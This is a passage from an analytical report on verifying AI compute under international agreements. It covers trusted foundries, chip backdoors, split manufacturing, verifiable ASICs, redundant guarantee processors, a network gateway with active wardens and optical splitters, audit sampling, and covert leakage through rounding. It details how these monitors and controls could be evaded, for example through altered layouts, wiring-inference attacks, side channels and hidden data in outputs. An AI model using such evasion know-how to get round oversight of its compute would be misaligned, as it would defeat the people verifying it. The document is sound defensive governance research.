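Aarne and Petrie would publish the whole procedure and pay outsiders to find weaknesses in it. They argue that secrecy would gain little because the most likely attackers are the participating states, which would know the procedure anyway. They would let intelligence agencies and other groups try to corrupt the production process, and reward any that succeeded. This is one of the better ideas in the plan because it would produce evidence about whether the oversight works.

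To defeat all the layers, an attacker would have to compromise several machines unnoticed, alter particular batches, and corrupt the random allocation. The attack would still fail if the final sample included an altered chip and imaging revealed the backdoor. Aarne and Petrie consider this extremely difficult even for a small number of chips. They are probably right about an attacker who starts inside the factory. But an attacker who changes the agreed layout before production starts avoids most of these layers, because every machine and chip will match the altered file.

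### One plant and one government

One objection to confining production to a few trusted foundries is that everything then depends on them. Whether this is bad depends on what the buyer fears. Suppose each foundry has a 2 percent chance of being corrupt, independently of the others, and a corrupt foundry alters every chip it makes. A buyer could order all its chips from one foundry or split the order equally among five.

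| | One foundry | Five foundries |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of receiving any altered chips | 2% | 9.6% |
| Share of chips altered if one foundry is corrupt | 100% | 20% |
| Average share of altered chips | 2% | 2% |

Suppose each foundry has a 2 percent chance of being compromised and producing altered chips. A developer who wants to keep model weights secret is better off with one foundry than with five, because any altered chip might leak them. A government that fears losing all its datacenters in a war is better off with five, because one compromised foundry would then affect only some of them. The average share of altered chips is 2 percent either way, so using fewer foundries reduces it only if overseers, with fewer plants to watch, can lower each plant's chance of being compromised.

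A plant can also fail its customers without any wrongdoing, by closing or falling behind, as IBM's sale and GlobalFoundries' decision showed. Overseeing two foundries instead of one would reduce this risk. But each foundry has its own process design kit, so a design house can't send the same layout to both, and the second version needs its own review.

A second objection is that a government can order a foundry on its territory to cheat. Resident inspectors from rival states are a partial answer, since the managers would have to hide any change to the chips from them. The government could expel the inspectors, but that would warn everyone to stop buying. The warning wouldn't fix chips already delivered, and the inspectors might never notice a well-hidden change.

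The US program dealt with this problem for a single government, and its solution doesn't transfer well. American security clearances and the special security agreement helped make GlobalFoundries acceptable to the Pentagon despite its foreign owner. But a Chinese buyer would find a factory more worrying if the US government had vetted its staff. The background checks Aarne and Petrie propose would look for ties to intelligence agencies, and some employees who passed one scheme's checks might fail the other's.

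### Trade secrets and new factories

Foundries guard their production methods closely. Dorschel and colleagues observe that foundries' process knowledge and equipment are beyond the reach of individual design firms. An inspector who understands the process well enough to notice a suspicious step could also take useful knowledge home. A permanent inspection post inside TSMC would therefore be valuable to a state that can't yet make leading-edge chips, even if no one was cheating.

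One reply is to restrict the closest oversight to guarantee processors made on an older process, where there is less worth stealing. Another is to let inspectors check production data without seeing all of it, using the kind of protected data sharing that Ilhan and colleagues want. For instance, a foundry might commit to a hash of its records each day and reveal only the entries for wafers that the inspectors choose later. It could still enter false data, but it couldn't rewrite the record once it knew which wafers they had picked. Some secrets would still be exposed, and the foundry and its government would have to decide whether the agreement was worth the exposure.

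The fourth premise may also stop being true. Ansari argues that the period in which concentrated manufacturing makes hardware governance practical is ending. He cites an estimate that on-chip metering, one of the mechanisms treaty verification would need, would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. Work that began in April 2026, when his paper appeared, would finish between late 2031 and 2034.

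Governments are paying to spread out chip production. By July 2025, the US Commerce Department had awarded 19 companies $30.9 billion in direct funding for 40 semiconductor projects, according to GAO (2025). Two of the companies also received $5.5 billion in loans. Nearly 40 percent of the projects are meant to produce leading-edge logic chips. Protecting buyers against losing access to a single region is a good reason for these subsidies, but they also increase the number of sites an overseer has to cover.

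This objection is stronger over ten years than over three. New plants often belong to companies already on the list, and an overseer could manage 30 sites almost as well as 20. A secret plant would be a more serious problem. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can currently build one for frontier AI chips, because it would be too large and complex. If dangerous AI systems come to need much less computing power, simpler factories would be enough, and hiding one would become feasible.

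### Whose foundry? The H20 dispute

This argument assumes that buyers can agree on whom to trust. A dispute between China and NVIDIA over the H20 accelerator in July 2025 showed how hard that is. NVIDIA had designed the H20 to fit within US export limits and sold it mainly to Chinese customers.

On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20 chip. It cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips, and quoted unnamed American experts as saying that NVIDIA's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. The regulator published no technical evidence that the H20 contained either function.

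In an August company post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's chips did not have such features and should not have them. He argued that a hidden control would be a weakness for hackers to find. He cited the Clipper chip, a US encryption device of the 1990s, which had built-in government access and in which researchers found flaws.

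Reber gives a good reason for NVIDIA not to build in a hidden switch, but a Chinese buyer still can't check that it hasn't. The buyer can't inspect the full design, and neither attestation nor a trusted foundry would rule out a switch. TSMC made the H20, and even if Chinese inspectors had monitored every machine, they could have established only that the chips matched NVIDIA's layout. The regulator was suspicious of what NVIDIA might have put in that layout, or might add through signed firmware, at the US government's request.

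Even so, the dispute had commercial effects. In August 2025 news organizations reported that Chinese officials were urging companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work, and that NVIDIA had asked suppliers to pause production. In November NVIDIA told investors that its H20 sales in the latest quarter had been insignificant. Fear of backdoors may not fully explain this, because China also wants to build up its own chip industry and the H20 was a bargaining point in trade talks with the United States.

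Later events gave Chinese buyers more reason to worry about future chips, though no new evidence about the H20. NVIDIA's location software, its fleet-monitoring service and the Chip Security Act are all public, so none of them is a backdoor. But the act's progress through Congress shows that US lawmakers are willing to decide what exported chips must do, which is the concern the Chinese regulator had raised.

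China could avoid relying on NVIDIA and TSMC by using accelerators that Chinese companies design and make. If the United States then had to verify what a Chinese datacenter was computing, its inspectors would have to take a Chinese designer's word about the chips, as a regulator has to take NVIDIA's.

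## Dividing a chip so that fewer makers need to be trusted

Rival states don't have to agree on who makes a whole accelerator if they can agree on who makes the few circuits that security depends on. A designer can put those circuits in a small separate part, have a trusted maker produce it, and order everything else from whichever foundry is best. This works best for tasks that need only a small circuit, such as checking a signature, which the trusted part can do alone. Training a model takes the whole accelerator, so the trusted part can only hide information from the other parts, check their results or restrict what they do.

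### What an older process node offers and costs

A small part doesn't need a leading-edge process node, and many more companies can make chips on an older one. *Verifiable ASICs*, a 2016 study of custom chips by Wahby, Howald and colleagues, put the number of top-end foundries at 13, in only five countries.

Outsiders can also inspect an older chip more easily. Foundries normally keep their process design kits secret, which prevents designers from publishing layouts based on them. In a Flashbots survey of the exceptions, the most advanced published kit was for a 130 nm process. With such a kit, a designer can release the full layout for anyone to compare with the chip. The comparison is also more reliable for older chips, since the microscope study of four chips missed changes only at 28 nm, where some cells look identical. Inspectors don't save much time, however. A circuit takes up about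 22 times as much area at 130 nm as at 28 nm, but the microscope can use pixels about 4.6 times as wide, so it needs roughly as many of them.

Flashbots estimates that the same chip can cost 20 times as much at 130 nm as at 28 nm, with power or speed 5 to 10 times worse. Larger features are also easier to probe, so a security chip on an older node has a greater need for a protective enclosure. Wahby and colleagues used design software to compare a circuit for multiplying 61-bit numbers at two nodes much further apart.

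| | 350 nm | 45 nm | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per multiplication | 220 nJ | 0.21 nJ | About 1,050 |
| Area | 2.7 mm² | 0.069 mm² | About 39 |
| Delay | 26 ns | 2.3 ns | About 11 |

These ratios limit what a trusted part can do. Petrie and Aarne want a guarantee processor, the small chip that monitors an accelerator, to be able to recheck the work of one of the 192 processing units in a Blackwell GPU. If the GPU uses 1,200 watts, one unit's share is about 6 watts. On a node that needs ten times the energy per operation, the guarantee processor would use about 63 watts, or 5 percent of the GPU's power. On a node that needs a thousand times the energy, it would use more than 6 kilowatts, too much to be practical.

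### Hiding the upper wiring from the foundry

The transistors at the bottom of a chip have the finest features, and the wiring above them gets coarser toward the top. In split manufacturing, an advanced but untrusted foundry makes the transistors and the lowest wiring. It then ships the unfinished wafers to a trusted foundry, which uses older equipment to add the upper wiring. IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, proposed the idea, and several groups have shown that it is feasible, according to *Rethinking Split Manufacturing* (2017).

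The first foundry receives what *Obfuscating the Interconnects* (2020) calls a "sea of gates", with most of the connections missing. If the foundry can't tell which gates handle the device key, it can't aim a Trojan at them. It could still sabotage the chip indiscriminately or alter a part with a recognizable shape, such as a block of memory.

Ordinary design software places connected gates close together to keep the wires short, so in a proximity attack the foundry joins each loose end to a nearby gate. Later attacks add other clues, such as the routes of the lower wires. *Obfuscating the Interconnects* reports that one attack inferred most of the missing wires in selected designs. Others produced only a set of likely partners for each loose end. *A Survey on Split Manufacturing* (2020) found that published results conflict, with some researchers claiming to reconstruct circuits almost perfectly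 and others recovering few of the hidden connections.

A defense that stops piracy can still leave the chip's user exposed to a Trojan, because an attacker may need to recover only a few of the connections that the trusted foundry adds. Suppose that foundry adds 10,000 connections and the untrusted one can guess each with 99 percent accuracy. The untrusted foundry would get about 100 wrong, so a pirated copy of the chip probably wouldn't work. But to insert the A2 Trojan, it would need to find only the wire that triggers the Trojan and the bit that the Trojan changes, and it would identify both correctly about 98 percent of the time.

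Designers have responded in two ways. *Rethinking Split Manufacturing* proposes layouts that reveal less about the hidden connections. In *A New Paradigm in Split Manufacturing* (2019), the designer adds gates that work correctly only with a secret key, which the trusted foundry sets in the upper wiring. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible settings, and the designer arranges the layout so that it gives the first foundry no hints about the right one. The paper includes a security proof for the classical case, in which the attacker has only the incomplete layout.

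A datacenter accelerator doesn't fit that case, because the foundry can buy one. *Protect Your Chip Design Intellectual Property* (2019) notes that split manufacturing assumes a trustworthy end user, and it describes an attack in which the attacker feeds inputs to a working chip and uses software to rule out any wiring that would have given different outputs. The foundry could also take the finished chip apart and photograph the upper wiring, including the connections that set the key. Both attacks come too late for the first production run, but a popular accelerator stays in production long enough for the foundry to alter a later run. Split manufacturing is therefore better suited to a military chip that never goes on sale.

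The buyer also still has to trust the designer, the second foundry and usually the companies that assemble and test the chip.

Petrie and Aarne mention field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs) as another way to keep a foundry from knowing what it is making. The owner of an FPGA sets its logic after manufacture. The chip's uniform structure may make it easier to inspect. The owner can also load any of several configurations that do the same job, so a Trojan designed in advance would probably miss the logic it was meant to attack. FPGAs are slower and use more power than fixed circuits, so they suit a guarantee processor better than an accelerator.

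### A slow trusted chip that checks a fast one

Wahby and colleagues assume that the untrusted foundry knows the whole design and may alter it in any way. Its fast chip, the prover, does the computation and returns the result with a proof. A slow chip from a trusted foundry, the verifier, checks the proof and will almost certainly reject a wrong result. The scheme is worthwhile only if the two chips together use fewer resources than a trusted chip doing the computation directly.

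The Zebra system treats a computation as an arithmetic circuit with d layers, each containing G additions or multiplications of whole numbers modulo a large prime. The verifier starts with the prover's claim about the output layer. It uses random challenges to reduce this to a claim about the layer before, and repeats this step until it reaches the inputs, which it already knows.

The reduction relies on a method called the sum-check protocol. Zebra encodes each layer as a polynomial that the prover has to add up over every combination of 0s and 1s. A small example with the polynomial f(x, y) = 2x + 3xy + 1 shows how the verifier can check such a sum:

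1. The prover claims that f(0,0), f(0,1), f(1,0) and f(1,1) add up to 11.
2. It sends F(t) = f(t,0) + f(t,1), which is 7t + 2. The verifier checks that F(0) + F(1) = 2 + 9 = 11.
3. The verifier picks a random number, say 5, and computes F(5) = 37. The prover now has to show that f(5,0) + f(5,1) = 37.
4. The prover sends H(t) = f(5,t), which is 15t + 11. The verifier checks that H(0) + H(1) = 11 + 26 = 37.
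5. The verifier picks another random number, say 4, and checks that H(4) = 71 matches its own calculation of f(5,4).

Now suppose the prover claims that the sum is 12. The true F gives 11, so the prover has to send a false version, such as 8t + 2. At t = 5 this gives 42 instead of 37, so the prover has another false sum to support. The two versions of F agree only at t = 0, so the error would disappear at this step only if the verifier picked 0. In Zebra's basic tests, the verifier chose from about 2^61 numbers.

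Adding four values directly would be quicker, but each extra variable doubles the number of values and adds only one round to the protocol. In the real system, the last step requires values from the next layer. The verifier doesn't know these values, so they become the next claim to check.

For a circuit with 20 layers of 16,384 gates each and 16,384 outputs, Wahby and colleagues' formula puts the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong result below about 1 in 1.6 quadrillion, however much computing power the prover has. By their estimate, the verifier does about 100,000 multiplications, compared with about 164,000 for running the circuit directly if half of its gates multiply. The saving is modest because the verifier must still process every input and output. The prover does much more work than the circuit itself requires, which is practical only because the prover is built on the newer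 process node.

With a verifier at 350 nm and a prover at 7 nm, Zebra roughly matched a trusted 350 nm chip on a 1,024-point number theoretic transform, a calculation used in signal processing and some cryptography. It did two to three times better than the trusted chip on larger transforms, and about twice as well on several hundred parallel elliptic-curve operations, which are common in public-key cryptography. Wahby and colleagues obtained these results from simulations and a cost model, without manufacturing the chips, and they extrapolated the 7 nm figures from older nodes.

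Zebra outperformed running the computation on the trusted chip alone only when the two chips' manufacturing processes were more than a decade apart and the computation had tens of thousands of operations. Even then, it was orders of magnitude less efficient than using the fast chip without proofs. A buyer who already trusts an up-to-date processor would probably do better to run the computation on that processor. Zebra is therefore most useful to a country whose own foundries are far behind.

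The computation must also consist mainly of additions and multiplications that can run in parallel. Comparisons, operations on individual bits and memory lookups make the circuit much larger. Neural networks are only partly suited to this method. Most of their work is matrix multiplication, but many also use comparisons, and accelerators usually use rounded decimal numbers instead of Zebra's exact whole numbers.

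A proof shows that the result is correct, but not that the prover kept the data secret. Wahby and colleagues assume that the prover can communicate only with the verifier, and they leave the builder to block leaks through channels such as the power supply. The prover can also refuse to answer, so the verifier may need a way to switch it off.

Zebra's least practical feature was that the verifier needed precomputed data, based on the random challenges, for each run. A system doing 10,000 runs a second would use up a 10-terabyte drive of this data in about a day, and someone trusted would have to deliver a new one. Wahby, Ji and colleagues called this a "preposterous assumption about daily delivery of hard drives" in a 2017 follow-up, *Full Accounting for Verifiable Outsourcing*.

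Their new system, Giraffe, does the preparation itself and counts that work in its totals. It runs many copies of the same calculation on different inputs and prepares once for all of them. In simulation, it used less energy than a trusted chip for about 30 or more copies. Giraffe could handle computations 500 times as large as Zebra, and with enough copies the prover's work fell to about ten times that of the calculation itself. It can also pick out the parts of a program worth sending to the prover and run the rest on the trusted side. But Giraffe still needed a large gap between the two nodes, and it compared less well on manufacturing cost than on energy.

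### An interposer that controls the traffic

Some processors consist of several small dies, called chiplets, mounted side by side on an interposer, a base that carries the wiring between them. A chiplet with a Trojan could read data meant for another chiplet, or impersonate one. *2.5D Root of Trust* (Nabeel, Ashraf and colleagues, 2020) proposes that a trusted maker produce only the interposer, which would include logic that checks all traffic. Commercial interposers with logic usually use mature process nodes, which more trusted foundries can supply.

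Each chiplet connects only to the interposer, so it has no wire that carries its neighbors' traffic. The interposer also attaches a fixed identity to everything that arrives at each connection, so chiplet 3 can't issue a request as chiplet 7. When a chiplet asks to read or write shared memory, the interposer checks the request against a list of permissions and blocks it if the list doesn't allow it.

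An earlier proposal stacked a monitoring chip on top of an ordinary processor. That monitor depended on special connections inside the processor, which a dishonest foundry could alter. The interposer doesn't depend on anything inside the chiplets. The designer could instead use a plain interposer and put the checks in a separate security chiplet, but all the traffic would then have to pass through that chiplet, and a trusted maker would have to make two parts instead of one.

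Nabeel and colleagues tested the idea in simulation with 64 very small Arm processor cores. An accelerator would be much harder, because logic on an older node would have to check its heavy memory traffic without slowing it down. A trusted company also has to mount the chiplets, and few companies can do advanced packaging.

The interposer can stop a chiplet from reaching forbidden data but can't detect whether it uses permitted data honestly. A chiplet that holds a model's weights could return wrong answers, or send the weights to another chiplet in messages the rules allow. Nabeel and colleagues also exclude leaks inside a chiplet and physical attacks by the machine's user from their threat model, so the design suits a government agency running its own machines better than a foreign verifier checking a datacenter's owner.

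Petrie and Aarne want to control traffic at the edge of the whole accelerator. Data going in or out would pass through the guarantee processor, which could be in a modified network card. This leaves much less traffic to check and doesn't require a new accelerator design, but it can't separate the dies inside the package.

### Chips from rival makers that must agree

Aarne and Petrie suggest that two blocs that distrust each other could each design and make a guarantee processor to the same specification. Every decision would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. If one bloc built in a backdoor that approved forbidden work, the other bloc's processor would still reject it. A country outside both blocs could rely on the device as long as it believed the blocs wouldn't collude.

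With three processors, the device could instead follow any two that agree. To see the difference, suppose that each chip has a 5 percent chance of being compromised, independently of the others. Two chips that must agree can give a false result only if both are compromised:

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%

This is an upper limit, because the two compromised chips also have to produce the same false result. But either chip can block the device by disagreeing, so the chance that somebody can block it is

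1 − 0.95² = 9.75%

With two-of-three voting, an attacker needs at least two compromised chips to do either:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.725%

| Arrangement | Chance that a false result is possible | Chance that blocking is possible |
|---|---|---|
| One chip | 5% | 5% |
| Two that must agree | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| Two of three | 0.725% | 0.725% |
| Three that must agree | 0.0125% | 14.3% |

Requiring all the processors to agree makes sense when a false approval would be worse than a stopped machine. But a bloc could program its processors to disagree on a chosen date and shut down its rival's datacenters. Voting prevents this unless two makers cooperate. A state that fears being outvoted may still prefer to require agreement, for example on firmware updates.

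The calculation is valid only if the chips' risks of being compromised are independent. Suppose all the makers use the same design software, and there is a 1 percent chance that somebody has altered it to compromise every chip. If each chip's total risk stays at 5 percent, the chance of a false result from two matching chips rises from 0.25 to about 1.16 percent. For two-of-three voting, it rises from 0.725 to about 1.47 percent. In both cases, most of the risk comes from the shared software, and adding more chips can't bring it below 1 percent.

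A shared circuit design has the same effect, because each foundry would reproduce any backdoor in it. Separate designs are safer, although both teams could still follow a flawed specification. Foundries also buy equipment from the same suppliers, and a supplier with remote access to several factories might be able to alter the layout files stored there. Wahby and colleagues warn that two foundries might collude, especially since few can make advanced chips. Using an older node for the guarantee processor gives the blocs more foundries to choose from.

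The chips also have to give identical outputs when nothing is wrong. If two processors each generated their own random numbers, their outputs would differ immediately, so the specification has to define where randomness comes from. Signed reports are easier because each processor can sign with its own key, and a remote verifier can require both signatures without any hardware to compare them. But for a decision such as whether the accelerator may run, something inside the device has to compare the outputs and act on the result.

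Whoever controls that comparison controls the device. Aarne and Petrie would protect it with an enclosure that both blocs trust, or with several nested enclosures from different makers. The comparison circuit can be very simple, so the blocs could make it on an old node and inspect it thoroughly.

Requiring the chips' outputs to match only partly protects secrets. If one chip puts a stolen key into its output, the other chip's output will differ and the device will lock. But a compromised chip could leak the key through its power consumption or radio signals, and each additional chip that handles the key is another that might leak it this way.

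Duplicating the guarantee processor is much cheaper than duplicating the accelerator. In Aarne and Petrie's example, it raises security costs from 5 to 10 percent of the accelerator's price. To avoid duplication, they also suggest that each bloc make the enclosures for the other's chips, since each would then want a design that its rival can't open. They wouldn't do the same with guarantee processors, because a bloc could hide a flaw in them that lets it restrict its rival's chips.

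### The parties that remain

Split manufacturing helps with only one of the assumptions on Bellemare's list, that the chip matches its design. The other approaches can also protect against a dishonest designer, but only against the misconduct they check for.

| Design | Parties removed from the trusted set | Parties left in it |
|---|---|---|
| Split manufacturing | The foundry that makes the transistors, if it can't infer the wiring | Chip designer and its suppliers; upper-wiring foundry; assembler and tester; anyone who could pass a finished chip to the first foundry |
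| Verifiable ASICs | The prover's designer and foundry, for wrong results | The verifier's designer and foundry; the integrator that joins and isolates the chips; whoever prepares secret data for the verifier |
| Trusted interposer | Chiplet designers and foundries, for forbidden traffic between chiplets | Interposer designer and foundry; assembler; the machine's operator; chiplet makers, for correct results |
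| Two chips that must agree | Either maker acting alone, for false results | Both makers, not to collude; each maker, not to block the device; makers of the comparison circuit and enclosure; shared suppliers |
| Two-of-three voting | Any one maker acting alone, for false results and blocking | Any two makers, not to collude; makers of the voting circuit and enclosure; shared suppliers |

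## Datacenters shared by parties that do not trust each other's chips

A pair of processors whose outputs must match still needs a comparison circuit and an enclosure that both sides accept, and rival states may not be able to agree even on those. Suppose China and the United States agree not to train AI models above a certain size, and a Chinese company runs 100,000 accelerators that Chinese firms designed and made. The company is the Prover, the party whose computing is checked, and the US government is the Verifier. The Verifier won't rely on reports signed by Chinese chips, and the Prover won't let an American monitoring device near its model weights if the device might send them to the United States.

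An inspector that both sides trusted could look at everything and report only whether the company had kept the rules. Petrie and colleagues think it would be extremely hard to find or create a body that all the major powers would trust with that much authority, so researchers have looked for technical substitutes.

### Evidence from the AI chip itself

Many AI chips can already sign reports about the software they load, and some companies want to extend this to whole training runs. Petrie and Aarne describe one such company's approach, that of EQTY Lab. The keys built into the main processor and GPU sign a record of the first software loaded, and a temporary key signs the data and code that the machine loads later. An auditor can then check the developer's logs against these signatures. But the owner can still run other software without recording it.

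Baker and colleagues think features built into chips could eventually check claims about AI work with the smallest margin of error. This is plausible because no outside device can measure as much of what a chip does. However, the Verifier has to trust the chip's designer and foundry, which are both Chinese in this example. If the company used NVIDIA's chips instead, the Prover would have reason to worry, rather than the Verifier.

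Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that new chip features would probably need the help of companies such as NVIDIA and Huawei. Each state would want proof that a feature had no hidden second purpose, but nobody can examine the whole structure of a leading-edge chip without destroying it. Several more years would pass before chips with the feature made up a meaningful share of the world's AI computing power. They are more hopeful about devices outside the chip, which they think might be designed, built and deployed in as little as several months with a focused effort. They estimate that a complete verification system would take a few years of serious work.

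### A guarantee processor beside the chip

The flexHEG proposal uses a guarantee processor in place of an inspector. The processor's design would be public, and all the parties would monitor its production. It would examine a training run locally and sign only a conclusion, for example that the run used fewer operations than an agreed limit. The Verifier wouldn't learn the exact number of operations or anything else about the model.

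Petrie and Aarne list five sources of information that the processor could use. Each has a weakness.

| Source | What it could show | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator memory | The model's structure; snapshots for an audit | An attacker may falsify readings that pass through other components |
| Instructions sent to the accelerator | The kind of work | The accelerator may not do what it is told |
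| Network traffic | How accelerators divide a large job | Work that stays on one accelerator leaves little trace |
| Performance counters | Numbers of operations and memory accesses | The accelerator's own hardware supplies them |
| Power use | Unusual or undeclared activity | It gives little detail about the model |

Their most secure design, which they call an interlock, puts the guarantee processor on the only path by which data and instructions reach the accelerator. One accelerator in a large training run mostly multiplies matrices, which reveals little about the model, but the traffic between accelerators shows how their computations fit together. The interlock can also treat the accelerator as a black box, so the Verifier needs to know much less about the accelerator's internal workings.

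Guarantee processors could also control which accelerators work together. The owner declares the intended connections, and each processor creates a session key, encrypts it with the public keys of its approved partners and sends it only to them. Any other accelerator receives data it can't decrypt. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic would take work equal to about 3 percent of the chip's computing power, compared with about 11 percent for its memory traffic and 0.5 percent for its traffic to the wider network.

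A state that kept the only list of genuine public keys could add a false device's key to it. Petrie and Aarne suggest that every party monitoring production publish its own list, so that outsiders can compare them.

The enclosure must stop the owner from running a wire around the guarantee processor, altering it or reading its keys. Both sides therefore have to trust the designers, foundries and assemblers of the same guarantee processor and enclosure, though these are simpler than an accelerator.

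### New chips or new network cards

Petrie and Aarne think that adding a guarantee processor to all the leading accelerator designs might take one to four years. Using figures from Epoch AI, they estimate that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when the manufacturer starts work. If work had started when the estimate appeared in April 2025, the new chips would have displaced older ones around the start of 2029 at the earliest, although the proposal's goal was large-scale deployment by 2027. If the stock of AI chips grows more slowly than it has been, older chips will stay useful for longer.

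Changing the network card would be quicker. The card connects a server to the rest of the datacenter, and modern cards already contain programmable processors and encryption hardware. Operators can also replace it without redesigning the accelerator, as Amazon is doing in its NVL72 racks.

A guarantee processor on the card could monitor the traffic between servers, but not the NVLink traffic among the 72 GPUs in a rack. To monitor a job that fits in one rack, it would have to read the GPUs' memory, which NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode blocked outside devices from doing in 2025. Large cloud companies would also have to replace their own network hardware and software, which Petrie and Aarne expect to be possible but costly. An attacker could separate a card from its accelerator more easily than they could separate a circuit from the chip it is built into, so a retrofit depends more on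 the enclosure.

ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the flexHEG reports. By April 2025 there was a prototype that monitors an accelerator's power use in fine detail. Cankaya's working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, reports that the engineering company Amodo Design has compared ways to tap datacenter networks and run first experiments on wiping accelerator memory. Amodo is now testing whether optical taps work at the fastest link speeds and is hiring more engineers. Another company, TamperSec, is working on tamper-proof enclosures for accelerators.

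### A gateway that each side can watch

Cankaya advises researchers to put much less effort into AI chips or general-purpose processors that two rival states could both trust. Nuclear arms control specialists have tried for three decades to build electronic equipment that both sides would accept, but according to Cankaya they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a Secure Gateway Device that contains no processor both sides have to trust. All traffic between the datacenter and the outside world passes through it. The Prover could still train a forbidden model inside the datacenter, but the device is meant to make it infeasible to get the results out unnoticed.

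Outgoing data would pass through these steps:

1. A component called an active warden cleans each packet. Network protocols let the sender choose some of the values in a packet's header, and the warden overwrites these so that they can't carry a hidden message. It also sends the packets out on a fixed schedule.
2. A processor that the Verifier trusts hashes the packets' contents in groups.
3. The hashes travel to the Verifier through a component that the Prover controls, which removes any signal hidden in their timing or in the light that carries them.
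4. The Prover stores the data behind the hashes for as long as the agreement requires.
5. The Verifier later picks some of the hashes, and the Prover has to produce the matching data for an audit.

Step 2 lets the Verifier's processor read the Prover's data, which the Prover would normally refuse to allow. Passive optical splitters make this acceptable to the Prover. The simplest kind is a set of glass fibers fused together so that light entering one comes out of two. A splitter on the line to the Verifier gives the Prover a copy of everything sent. The Prover has the original data, so it can recompute the hashes and would notice if the processor had sent anything else.

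The Verifier, in turn, worries that the Prover's component in step 3 might change the hashes, so another splitter returns a copy of that component's output to the Verifier's processor. A splitter has no logic in which to hide a Trojan. Cankaya expects that both sides can check a splitter with a microscope, which is far easier than examining a chip with billions of transistors.

The warden also needs random numbers, because outsiders could hijack connections if its header values were predictable. Whoever chose these numbers could hide a message in them, so the two sides generate them together. Each side's device picks a number and commits to it, for instance by sending a hash, before either reveals its choice. The devices then combine the numbers bit by bit with the XOR operation, which gives 1 where the bits differ:

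1011 XOR 0110 = 1101

If either side picks its number at random, the result is random too. The numbers have to be much longer than four bits, because anyone could hash all 16 four-bit numbers and see which one the other side had chosen. The devices prepare the results in advance so that packets don't have to wait. Both sides use splitters to check that the warden applies the results in the right order.

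### How much an audit can find

The Verifier can check a random sample of the records. The chance of catching a false one follows the same formula as for inspecting sealed accelerators. If the Prover has misreported 0.1 percent of its records, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record. That chance is the same whether the datacenter produces a million records or a trillion, so the method is practical for very large sites.

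But in Cankaya's example, a fleet with 200,000 GPUs handles about 17 billion requests a day, so 0.1 percent is still 17 million requests. If only one record in a million were false, 3,200 checks would have a 0.3 percent chance of finding one. Repeating the 3,200 checks every day for a year would raise the chance to 69 percent if the cheating continued at the same rate. The formula also assumes that the Verifier recognizes every false record it checks.

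A mismatch doesn't prove that the Prover cheated, because a faulty memory bit or an error in the auditing software could also cause one. Cankaya warns that an agreement would soon collapse if the Verifier treated every fault as a violation, but that a Prover could pass off real violations as faults if the Verifier were too lenient. The two sides would need to measure ordinary error rates beforehand and agree on how to investigate any mismatches beyond those rates.

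### Where the audit takes place

The audited data may include customers' conversations and trade secrets, so the Prover won't simply hand it over. It has to go to a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that both sides have secured and that reports little more than whether the data passed. Baker and colleagues list building such clusters among the remaining tasks.

Harack and colleagues propose a neutral datacenter that the parties would build, maintain and guard together. The MIRI system instead puts the cluster inside the Prover's own datacenter, so that confidential data never leaves the site, even in encrypted form. A single neutral datacenter would be easier to guard than a room in every datacenter, but states would have to agree on its location and the data would have to travel there.

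The cluster also needs AI chips to repeat the Prover's computation, so the question of whose chips to trust arises again. Cankaya proposes using at least three small computers from different supply chains, with one trusted by the Prover, another by the Verifier and a third by a third party. All the computers receive the same data, and no result leaves the room unless their outputs match.

Each small computer would pass the heavy work to an ordinary accelerator that it doesn't trust, sending the inputs but not the output that the Prover claimed. The accelerator can't copy an output it hasn't seen, so it generally has to do the work to produce a match. The small computer then compares the two outputs itself, which takes very little circuitry.

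Cankaya treats any chip from another country's foundry as untrusted, even after inspection. A state without foundries would therefore have to rely on an ally's computer in the room. These computers have modest requirements, so an older process node might be enough, which would let more states take part.

The MIRI system uses the same hashing and splitters as the Secure Gateway Device, but it covers the whole process from recording the traffic to announcing a result. It can also monitor groups of a few hundred accelerators separately instead of a whole datacenter. The Verifier could optionally fill a machine's memory with random data and ask for random pieces of it within a time limit. A machine that had kept something else in its memory would have to fetch the missing pieces from elsewhere, which takes longer. The test also erases whatever the memory held before. It would take tens of minutes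 for a group's working memory and hours for its storage drives. Cankaya doesn't know of any demonstration that such a test can tell one server's memory from its neighbor's.

The two papers have the same lead author, so their agreement isn't independent support. The MIRI paper is a draft that asks specialists to find its mistakes, and it leaves open basic questions such as how to install the monitoring devices and power them securely.

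Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation is correct without revealing its private inputs, could eventually make the audit room unnecessary. In one system, proving a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters took 803 seconds on one GPU. At that speed, 100 GPUs could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If each proof covered one randomly chosen request and all of them passed, the Verifier could be 95 percent confident that less than 0.028 percent of requests broke the rules. But like Zebra's proofs, these don't exactly reproduce an accelerator's rounding.

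### What could still leak out

Rounding also causes the largest known leak in the gateway design. If a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. Accelerators add numbers in different orders depending on the hardware, the software and the number of requests they handle together, so a repeated computation may not give exactly the same output. If an auditor tolerates small differences, the output can carry some hidden information.

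Cankaya and colleagues estimate this room at about 0.1 bits per token, a token being a word or part of a word. In the worst case, 200,000 GPUs produce 2,000 tokens a second each and the Prover controls every output:

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

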